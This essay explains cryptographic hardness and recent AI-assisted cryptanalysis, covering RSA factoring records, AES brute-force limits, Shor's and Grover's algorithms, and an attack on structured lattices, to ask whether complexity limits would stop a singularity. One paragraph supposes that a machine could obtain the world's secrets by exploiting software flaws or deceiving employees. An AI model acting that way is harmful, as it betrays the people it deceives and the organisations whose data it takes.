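A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse on almost all inputs. A computer can calculate f(x) from x in polynomial time, but if someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). "Negligible" means that as n, the length of x, grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k. Whoever picked x already knows an answer and can use it as a key.

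An encryption scheme can be insecure even if it is based on an NP-hard problem. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a scheme based on the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. The receiver starts with an easy list in which each number exceeds the sum of the earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 15, 31, and disguises it by multiplying each number by a constant and keeping only the remainder after dividing by another. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time way to break the scheme. Subset sum is still NP-hard, but the lists this scheme produced were not hard cases.

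If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, because anyone can check a proposed x by calculating f(x). Nobody knows whether the reverse is true. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Every call* that secure cryptography requires P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP does not guarantee it, and mentions five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something with much the same consequences is true. In Heuristica, hard inputs exist but are about as hard to find as to solve. In Pessiland, hard inputs are common, but nobody can produce one together with its answer, so there are no one-way functions. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are enough for digital signatures and for encryption between people who already share a secret key. Cryptomania also has public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly.

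The main reason to think that the real world does not resemble Heuristica is that public-key encryption has worked for nearly fifty years. The success of SAT solvers, taken alone, might suggest that it does.

### How RSA depends on factoring

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, the best-known public-key system, in 1977. Its candidate one-way function multiplies two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in microseconds, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product, which means recovering the two primes.

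A toy version uses the primes 5 and 11. The receiver publishes their product, 55, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 7, the sender calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The receiver raises 13 to a secret exponent, 27, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 7, the original number. The secret exponent works because 3 × 27 = 81, which is one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Anyone who can factor 55 can work out the secret exponent in the same way.

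Factoring breaks RSA, but there might be a way to break it without factoring. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin writes that RSA is "(probably)" based on the difficulty of factoring, a problem people have studied for about 350 years.

Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, and most theorists believe it isn't. Stated as a yes-or-no question, the problem is whether a number has a prime factor below a given limit. A computer can quickly check either answer if it has the full list of prime factors. For SAT, a satisfying assignment proves a "yes", but nobody knows of a short proof of "no" for every unsatisfiable formula. If factoring were NP-hard, short proofs of "no" would exist for every problem in NP, which few theorists believe.

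Somebody could therefore find a fast factoring method without contradicting P ≠ NP. Peter Shor found one in 1994 for quantum computers, though it needs a much larger machine than any that exists.

The evidence that factoring is hard for ordinary computers is that people have tried and failed to find a fast method. The figure of 350 years overstates that evidence somewhat, because few people before 1977 had a reason to factor numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring methods have also improved a great deal since then. In 1977 RSA's inventors published a 129-digit challenge number, and Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Some 600 volunteers factored the challenge number in 1994 after eight months of work. Faster computers account for only part of the difference. Much of the rest came from the quadratic sieve, a better algorithm that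 Carl Pomerance devised in 1981.

Newer systems have a shorter track record. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, a candidate in the US government's competition for codes that resist quantum computers. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. The ideas behind SIKE had survived more than a decade of scrutiny, though far fewer people had studied them than had studied factoring.

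### What a longer key costs each side

Most modern factoring methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. To factor 91, for example, divide 10² by 91, which leaves a remainder of 9, or 3². So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. The best published method for large numbers is the number field sieve. It collects a huge supply of numbers whose prime factors are all small, then multiplies some of them together so that every prime appears an even number of times, which makes the product a square.

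The number of steps the sieve needs to factor N is about

exp((1.923 + o(1)) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9 and o(1) stands for a correction that shrinks toward zero as N grows. The exponent grows only a little faster than the cube root of the key's length, so the method takes subexponential time. The table leaves out the correction and gives each amount of work relative to an 829-bit number.

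| Length of N in bits | Work, relative to 829 bits | First public factorization of an RSA challenge number |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 1 | February 2020 |
| 862 | 2.6 | September 3, 2026 |
| 896 | 6.7 | September 19, 2026 |
| 1,024 | 200 | None |
| 2,048 | 230 billion | None |
| 3,072 | 9 × 10^17 | None |

By this formula, 1,024 bits is 30 times harder than 896, and 2,048 bits is about 1.2 billion times harder than 1,024. These ratios are approximate, partly because the formula also ignores memory requirements. If the correction raised the constant from 1.923 to 2.023 at all of these sizes, the ratios would rise to 36 and about 3.5 billion.

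Lengthening the key adds much less work for its owner than for an attacker. With schoolbook arithmetic, the number of steps the owner needs to decrypt a message grows as the cube of the key's length, so going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the owner's work by eight.

Suppose everybody's computers become 1,000 times faster. An attacker who could factor an 896-bit number can now factor one of about 1,170 bits in the same time. A defender who used 2,048-bit keys can now use keys of more than 20,000 bits without waiting any longer. Faster computers therefore widen the defender's lead, contrary to the speed argument for a singularity.

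This advantage covers only messages sent after people lengthen their keys. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it decades later with better computers. Bellovin points out that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't care who reads their shopping history by then.

### Trying every key

Once two computers have agreed on a secret key, they usually encrypt their data with a symmetric cipher, typically AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The best published attacks on full AES are barely faster than trying every key, so each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work. AES scrambles the data 14 times with a 256-bit key instead of 10 times with a 128-bit key, so the longer key takes the defender about 40 percent more work, while the attacker has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) times as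 many keys to try.

Landauer's limit gives a rough minimum for the energy needed to search for a key. If testing a key erased only one bit at room temperature, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^18 joules, which is as much electricity as the world generates in three days. Testing a key actually takes something like 10,000 bit-operations, and at the H100's energy use per operation, the whole search would use all the world's electricity for more than a billion years.

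Erasing just one bit for each possible 256-bit key would take at least about 3.4 × 10^56 joules, as much as converting nearly two billion Suns entirely into energy would release.

These figures don't quite rule out the search on physical grounds, since a reversible computer could avoid Landauer's limit. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's maximum rate, could take 2^256 steps in under a minute. But nobody expects to build one, and a defender who expected one could switch to a longer key. A better attack is a much more plausible threat to AES than a faster search.

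### The factoring record of September 2026

Factoring records help separate the effects of speed and insight. In May 2007 a team factored a 307-digit number whose special form makes sieve-based factoring much faster. The work took 11 months and 100 years of computer time, according to Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007), and researchers named 1,024-bit RSA keys as the next hurdle. Nineteen years later, nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA challenge number.

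*Integer factorization records* lists the record for numbers without a special form as 795 bits in November 2019 and 829 bits in February 2020. Factoring the 829-bit number, RSA-250, took about 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over tens of thousands of computers. The record then stood for six and a half years.

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on the previous record, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that he expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computing as that record; the formula gives 2.6 times. Thomé called the result "certainly feasible" but "not exactly low-hanging fruit". *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key of this length is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key.

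Scientific American first reported that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reported that he had used Cognition's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on September 19. In both cases, AI agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the researchers ran it on otherwise idle machines.

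The new record used the same mathematics as the 2020 record and needed about 6.7 times as much work. In the six and a half years between them, the computing power a dollar buys would have risen about thirteenfold at the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured for AI chips. The comparison is rough because sieving differs from AI workloads, but hardware had probably made an 896-bit factorization affordable some time earlier. The engineering to move the software onto the new chips had been missing, and the AI agents made that work cheap.

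More computing and better engineering can probably break 1,024-bit keys. With the 2020 software and processors, breaking one such key would take about 540,000 core-years. Weis said these keys are now vulnerable to many organizations that have data centers with large numbers of graphics processors.

On the same basis, breaking a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 630 trillion core-years. That is about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record, or 35 doublings. At one doubling every 1.7 years, making up the difference with better chips alone would take about sixty years.

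In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found within weeks, guided by human experts. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026), one bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that factoring many keys together can take far less work per key than the usual estimates for a single key. An organization may therefore be wrong to judge its old keys safe because each would take too much work to attack. For more than a decade, standards bodies have advised people to abandon 1,024-bit RSA keys.

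### New mathematics

A new mathematical idea can speed up an attack more than any plausible improvement in hardware. AI systems began to produce such ideas in cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, which cryptographers study to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use.

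Aaronson wrote on November 27 that it would be "astonishing" good luck if every current protocol survived "the newly superhuman AI mathematicians". He had heard only rumors of attacks on deployed systems. A day later, Basu and Sabin reported that no one had publicly shown that AI could break any widely used modern encryption.

The first official sign of such an attack came on December 2, when the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's announcement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography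 that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They are not publishing the methods. The discoveries are unrelated to Anthropic's papers on lattices, which concern attacks by future quantum computers.

The companies didn't name the affected systems, but the cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred them from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". An elliptic curve system repeatedly adds a point on a curve to itself under a special rule. A computer can do a huge number of additions quickly by doubling, but nobody had published a fast way to work out the number of additions from the final point. The best general attack took about 2^128 steps for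 a 256-bit curve. Engineers could use much shorter keys than in RSA because this attack was fully exponential and nothing like the number field sieve was available.

*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report of December 7 that supports Valsorda's inference. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography and that exploiting it doesn't require a quantum computer. Nobody outside a small circle knows how severe the flaw is. As a hypothetical example, if the new attack took 2^88 steps instead of 2^128, the speedup would equal 40 doublings of computer speed, or nearly seventy years of progress in chips.

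AI may have made no progress on factoring. Bellovin takes it as a sign of this that the NSA still accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, warned about RSA as well as elliptic curves. He may just have been urging everyone to leave both, since a large quantum computer would break both. The NSA's specific recommendations seem to be better evidence, although an agency protecting a secret might not want its advice to reveal exactly what is weak.

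The absence of a published attack is now weaker evidence that a problem is hard than it used to be. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a November 30 report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring. If the leading laboratories avoid a problem or keep their results secret, another year without a public break adds little evidence. Decades of open attempts by academics still count, but they also missed whatever the models found in 2026.

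### What unbroken codes imply for a singularity

Cryptography is a clear counterexample to the claim that enough speed makes every problem tractable. Computers have become vastly faster since 1977, but codes have become harder to break by brute force because defenders used some of the extra speed for longer keys. If AES with 256-bit keys has no undiscovered weakness, even a machine far more intelligent than people couldn't read a message by searching for its key.

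An AI that couldn't break encryption could still be very powerful, because most attackers don't try to break the mathematics. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways the NSA gets around encryption, based on documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Agents can intercept a computer in the mail and alter its hardware, tap the private cables between a company's data centers, or obtain a key with a court order. According to the essay, the exact difficulty of factoring is often one of the things that matter least to a system's security. A machine that was good at finding software flaws or deceiving employees could obtain most of the world's secrets without breaking a single cipher.

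The recent discoveries also fit Good's version of the singularity argument better than Kurzweil's. The elliptic curve problem had withstood about forty years of faster hardware and human study until better mathematics from an AI system apparently weakened it. This is one case of machine insight doing what faster hardware couldn't, although it doesn't show whether such insights would keep coming or would help a machine improve itself.

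Defenders can often respond to a new attack by switching to longer keys or different mathematics, but they need time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own vulnerable systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Other organizations may take much longer. Experts told Basu and Sabin that many organizations don't know which algorithms they use, and that upgrading can mean physically replacing equipment.

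## Would quantum computers remove the barrier?

Walsh's complexity objection has an exception for unusual machines. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agrees with Walsh's point that most complexity limits apply only to current models of computation. He suggests that quantum computers or "hypercomputers" might avoid those limits. A hypercomputer would solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve in any amount of time, but nobody has a workable design for one. Companies are building quantum computers, so these offer the only real test of the idea.

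Yampolskiy answered all six of Walsh's arguments and leaned further toward a singularity than Walsh did. To Walsh's example of a system whose gains halve each time, he replied that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is true, but this sum grows too slowly to be called an explosion, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10. On undecidable problems, he replied that a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent. Quantum computers wouldn't help with those problems. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly, so a quantum computer can solve only what an ordinary one could solve eventually, though it might be much faster.

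### Why a quantum computer can't just try every answer

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both, in which each value has a number called its amplitude. A set of 300 qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2^300 possible strings of 0s and 1s, and each string corresponds to one assignment of the 300-variable formula described earlier. A quantum computer can evaluate the formula on this whole superposition in a single run, so people often say it tries every answer at once.

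However, nobody can read all the amplitudes. Measuring the qubits gives a single string, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and destroys the rest of the superposition. If the amplitudes are all equal, the computer has only checked a random assignment, which could have been chosen just as well by tossing 300 coins. Aaronson keeps a reminder at the top of his blog, where he published *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), that quantum computers won't solve hard problems "by just trying all solutions in parallel".

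Quantum computers gain their advantage from interference, which is possible because amplitudes can be negative. One basic operation turns a 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, with an amplitude of about 0.707 for each. It turns a 1 into the same superposition, except that the amplitude for 1 is −0.707. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes through this operation twice. The two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +0.5 each, which add up to 1. The qubit therefore always ends at 0, although measuring it halfway through would have given 0 or 1 with equal probability.

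A useful quantum algorithm makes the computational paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right answers reinforce each other. The programmer has to arrange this without knowing which answers are right, and for most problems nobody knows how.

### How Shor's algorithm finds a hidden period

Factoring is the famous exception. Dividing the powers of 3 by 91 leaves the remainders 3, 9, 27, 81, 61 and 1, and then the same six repeat, so the period is 6. Halfway through the period, 3³ leaves 27, and 27² leaves 1, so 91 divides 27² − 1, which equals 26 × 28. Neither 26 nor 28 is a multiple of 91, so each must share a prime factor with it, which is 13 for 26 and 7 for 28.

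Once an ordinary computer knows the period, it can do the rest almost instantly. But for a 2,048-bit number the period usually has hundreds of digits, so listing the remainders until they repeat is hopeless. Shor's 1994 algorithm finds the period by interference. For 91, it works like this:

1. Put 14 qubits into an equal superposition of all the exponents from 0 to 16,383.
2. Calculate the remainder for every exponent in a single run, and store it in a second set of qubits.
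3. Measure the second set. If the result is 27, the first set now contains only the exponents that give 27, which are 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on.
4. Apply a quantum version of the Fourier transform to the first set.
5. Measure the first set.

Measuring the first set right after step 3 would give only one random exponent, such as 4,233, which doesn't reveal the spacing. The Fourier transform gives each number from 0 to 16,383 a new amplitude, with a contribution from every remaining exponent. These contributions combine like arrows, which point the same way and add up for numbers close to a multiple of 16,384/6, but point in all directions and cancel for the others. The final measurement might give 2,731, which is almost one sixth of 16,384 and so reveals a period of 6.

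Some results reveal only part of the period or nothing, and some starting numbers don't work, so the computer may have to try again. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a formalization that AI agents helped write, assumes that each of three attempts has at most a one-in-two chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is at most one in eight.

With schoolbook arithmetic, the number of steps a quantum computer needs to break an RSA key by factoring grows roughly as the cube of the key's length, as does the owner's work in decrypting a message. Lengthening the key therefore no longer gives the owner the huge advantage described earlier. Quantum computers would remove this supposed barrier, but factoring probably isn't NP-hard, so the result doesn't extend to problems such as SAT or the travelling salesman.

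### Grover's search and its limit

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm applies to a much wider range of problems but gives a much smaller speedup. It searches for one marked item among N, using only a test that recognizes the item. It starts by giving every item the same amplitude, then repeats two operations. The first reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude. The second reflects every amplitude about the average, so an amplitude below the average ends up the same distance above it.

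With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the marked item's amplitude makes it −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting all four amplitudes about that average changes the three unmarked ones from 1/2 to 0 and the marked one from −1/2 to 1. One round therefore finds the item with certainty, whereas checking items one at a time could take three tests. With N items, each early round adds about 2/√N to the marked amplitude, so the search takes about 0.79 × √N rounds.

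For a 128-bit key, this reduces about 2^128 tests to about 2^64. At a million tests a second, a generous speed for a quantum computer, 2^64 tests would still take nearly 600,000 years. Splitting the keys among a million machines would make an ordinary search a million times faster but a quantum search only 1,000 times faster, because a quantum computer's search time falls only with the square root of the number of keys. Switching to a 256-bit key would bring the quantum search back up to about 2^128 tests.

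With Grover's search, trying every assignment for SAT takes 2^(n/2) tests instead of 2^n. If quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones, this would double the number of variables a computer could handle in a given time. But the best ordinary 3-SAT method mentioned earlier takes 1.307^n steps, or about 2^(0.39n), which is already fewer than Grover's search needs to cover all the assignments. Grover's technique can often speed up the better method too, but the running time is still exponential.

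In the 1990s, Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no better quantum algorithm for unstructured search exists. They compared how an algorithm runs on a list with no marked item and on a list with one marked item. Its behavior can differ only to the extent that its tests put amplitude on the marked position. In each test, the squares of the amplitudes across the N positions add up to 1, so a typical position gets an amplitude of about 1/√N. After T tests, the two runs can differ by at most about 2T/√N, so the algorithm needs on the order of √N tests to tell the lists apart reliably.

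This theorem doesn't prove that SAT is hard for quantum computers, because it covers only algorithms that learn about a formula by testing assignments. A solver can also read the formula's clauses, as clause-learning solvers do. The theorem does mean that a fast quantum algorithm for SAT, if one exists, has to use the formula's structure.

### No exponential gain from random data

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that would partly answer how much structure a quantum computer needs in a problem to gain a large speedup. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved it in November 2026. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run.

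The theorem counts "looks", the number of times a computer reads its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions in superposition. If the string has a regular period, as in Shor's algorithm, the quantum computer can need exponentially fewer looks. Random strings almost never have such a pattern. For yes-or-no questions, the theorem shows that an ordinary computer can closely estimate the quantum computer's chance of outputting yes on all but a small fraction of strings. The number of looks this takes grows only as a fixed power of the number the quantum computer uses.

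The ordinary computer does this by reading the most important bits first. Suppose the quantum computer's chance of answering yes is 0.1, plus 0.5 if the fourth bit is 1, plus 0.1 if the third is 1, plus 0.2 if the first two are both 1. The fourth bit changes the chance most, so the ordinary computer reads it first. After a quantum computer has looked at the input T times, its chance of answering yes is given by a formula of this kind, in which no term combines more than 2T bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that unless such a formula is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. If they are right, an ordinary computer can read that bit, simplify the formula and repeat until the value hardly varies.

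Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, disputed the AI researcher Pedro Domingos's announcement that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. The proof rules out a kind of speedup that most experts already doubted. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, and it doesn't cover problems that require finding a solution rather than answering yes or no. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum speedup on random data for one such problem.

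The theorem also does not apply to simulating physics and chemistry, where quantum computers may be most useful. The exact calculation with 50 electrons in 50 orbitals is infeasible on ordinary computers, but a quantum computer could represent all the arrangements at once with about 100 error-free qubits. OpenAI's hardness proof for charged particles means that some cases would be infeasible for quantum computers too, but chemists may rarely need those. For a machine that designs materials or drugs, quantum simulation could matter much more than breaking codes.

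### The machine needed to break RSA

The practical obstacle to Shor's algorithm is that qubits are unreliable. Engineers have to combine many physical qubits into each "logical" qubit, whose errors they can detect and correct. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He kept the same assumptions about the hardware, so the twentyfold reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and error correction.

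Several estimates from 2026 go further. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, assumed cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits that strongly suppress one of the two basic kinds of error, so most of the error correction can target the other. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) reduces the number of arithmetic steps and gives results for both the hardware Gidney assumed and cat qubits.

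| Estimate for 2,048-bit RSA | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Standard superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Standard superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Londe, October 2026 | Cat | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Londe, faster version | Cat | 611,000 | 1.25 hours |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | Standard superconducting | 1 million | 2.66 days |
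| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | Cat | 51,703 | 13.5 hours |

The cat-qubit figures depend on very good hardware. Londe's lowest figure assumes qubits that go about 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1, and it rises to 45,000 if they flip about once an hour. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's million-qubit figure also assumes no defective qubits. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, found that spreading the work over linked modules of trapped atoms would add only about 10 percent to the time.

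*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes circuits designed with the help of a language model. They need fewer than a billion of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 2.7 billion in the 2019 design.

The machines are far behind. IBM's Condor chip of 2023 has 1,121 qubits. In 2025 physicists at Caltech trapped about 6,100 atoms as qubits, but did not run a computation on them. Google's Willow chip, which researchers used in 2024 to show that adding qubits can reduce the error rate, has only 105. The monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* listed 21 as the largest number factored by Shor's algorithm on real hardware as of December 1, 2026. Because 21 is easy to factor by hand, that record is a poor measure of how close the threat is. Error rates and the number of logical qubits are better measures.

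### The lattice result of November 30, 2026

Because Shor's algorithm would break both RSA and elliptic curves, the US standards agency NIST chose replacements in advance. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them amounts to solving a large set of slightly wrong equations, such as 5x + 3y + 7z ≈ 4, in arithmetic that keeps only remainders. A computer could easily solve exact equations by eliminating one unknown after another, but here each elimination also combines the errors, which soon swamp the answer.

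ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices to keep keys short. Each row of numbers in a block is a shifted copy of the row before, apart from some sign changes, so the system can store one row instead of 256. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* on November 7 that the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography appeared to resist efficient quantum algorithms despite decades of effort, but this was no longer entirely true three weeks later.

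On November 30 Anthropic published four papers produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems of the kind behind both standards. The news had leaked over the preceding days. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a cryptographic hash of the title, a scrambled version he could later use to prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The hash function worked as intended, but a one-way function can't protect an input that somebody can guess.

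Before he had seen the paper, Aaronson concluded from its title that these systems could no longer count as post-quantum. He then added an important qualification, which Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes. The running time is quasi-polynomial in the size of each block, n, but exponential in a power of the number of blocks, k. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a review group of 21 cryptographers, gives the time as roughly

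n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use n = 256, and get more security by increasing k. The speedup appears when n grows, so it applies to a way of enlarging these systems that the standards don't use.

For n = 256, log n is 8, so the formula gives 2 to the power of 64 × poly(k). If poly(k) were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps, the same as Grover's search for a 128-bit key. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard, which implies that poly(k) is well above 16. Previously known attacks are vastly faster, and those are also far beyond practical reach. Cryptographers are still concerned because security now depends partly on poly(k), a factor in the exponent of a very new algorithm's running time. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but nobody knows whether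 it can improve enough to threaten either standard.

The other findings were mostly reassuring. Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure. Years earlier, Aaronson had asked why NIST didn't accept longer keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. His worry fits the new algorithm, which, like Shor's, exploits regularity, in this case the same regularity that makes the keys short.

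CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards. Shor's algorithm would need only about 2^31 of its most expensive operations to break 2,048-bit RSA, so staying with RSA is much riskier than relying on structured lattices. The group advises organizations to:

- use the highest security level that each application can support
- combine systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both
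- design software so that they can replace any one system quickly

It also calls for standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even less efficient ones. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST has already chosen a backup, HQC, that relies on different mathematics. Ryan (2026) recommends in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that anyone already using the lattice standards do nothing for now, because a mistake during a hasty change is the greater risk.

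The US government has not changed course either. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance of December 2 left the lattice standards in place, and that a presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a joint statement in which eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster move.

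### Insight as a substitute for speed

Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh repeats an earlier argument of his that if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better approximations will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". The 2026 results count against the claim about hardware. Better algorithms slowed the growth in running time for 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, and for structured lattice problems, which aren't known to be. Neither advance has practical use yet, and the lattice algorithm would need a quantum computer that nobody can build. But no increase in the speed of ordinary chips would have produced either.

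Some of the gains are large enough to matter at realistic problem sizes. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. Grover's search also effectively halves the strength of a symmetric key, but it requires a large quantum computer.

The case for escaping complexity limits with quantum computers is therefore weaker than Yampolskiy suggested. They would make factoring and some chemistry problems feasible, but exhaustive search would still take exponential time. A machine that finds new structure in old problems could remove more barriers than a quantum computer, but only where such structure exists. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what their models tried, which systems withstood the attempts and how much effort went into each. This information would help show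 where there may be no structure to find.

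## Would a singularity follow if P equalled NP?

Even with quantum computers, exhaustive search would take exponential time. A practical polynomial-time method for SAT would remove that barrier for every problem in NP. Few people expect one, and 88 percent of respondents in a 2019 poll thought that P differs from NP (Croucher, 2026, *Pope Francis Saw the 'Gates of Hell'*). But the possibility is a good test of the complexity objection, because if intractable problems are what prevents a runaway, making them easy should start one.

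### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Kurt Gödel worked out one consequence in the 1956 letter to von Neumann mentioned earlier. Von Neumann was seriously ill and died the next year, and the letter came to light only around 1989, according to *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2014).

Mathematicians had known since 1936 that no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement. Gödel (1956) asked about a machine with a narrower task, deciding whether a given statement has a proof of length n. Such a machine can exist, because it can try every string of n symbols. Gödel wanted to know how fast the number of steps must grow with n. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², mathematicians could choose the axioms and leave the rest of the work on yes-or-no questions to the machine. They would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless.

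There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check them all. At a billion steps per second, a method that took n² steps for strings of n bits would finish the 1,000-bit case in a millisecond.

Gödel thought such a method was "completely within the realm of possibility". Number theorists already knew of some problems where a method reduces N trials to about (log N)² steps. Gödel wondered whether testing for prime numbers was another. In 2002, three Indian computer scientists found a polynomial-time test.

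In Gödel's scenario, faster hardware would matter a lot. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP has 73,000 lines of Lean, or about 23 million bits at 40 characters a line. If finding a proof of n bits took n² steps, ignoring the constant, finding one of this length would take about six days at a billion steps per second. Croucher reports that Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, came out in November 2026 and runs to 17 million lines. A proof that long would take about 940 years to find at the same speed, but only about eight hours on a computer a million times faster.

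AI systems found both proofs without a fast method for NP, so part of what Gödel hoped for has happened anyway. The main thing still missing is a guarantee that no short proof exists when the search fails. Gödel's machine would provide that guarantee, but current AI systems can miss a short proof.

### The smallest circuit that fits the data

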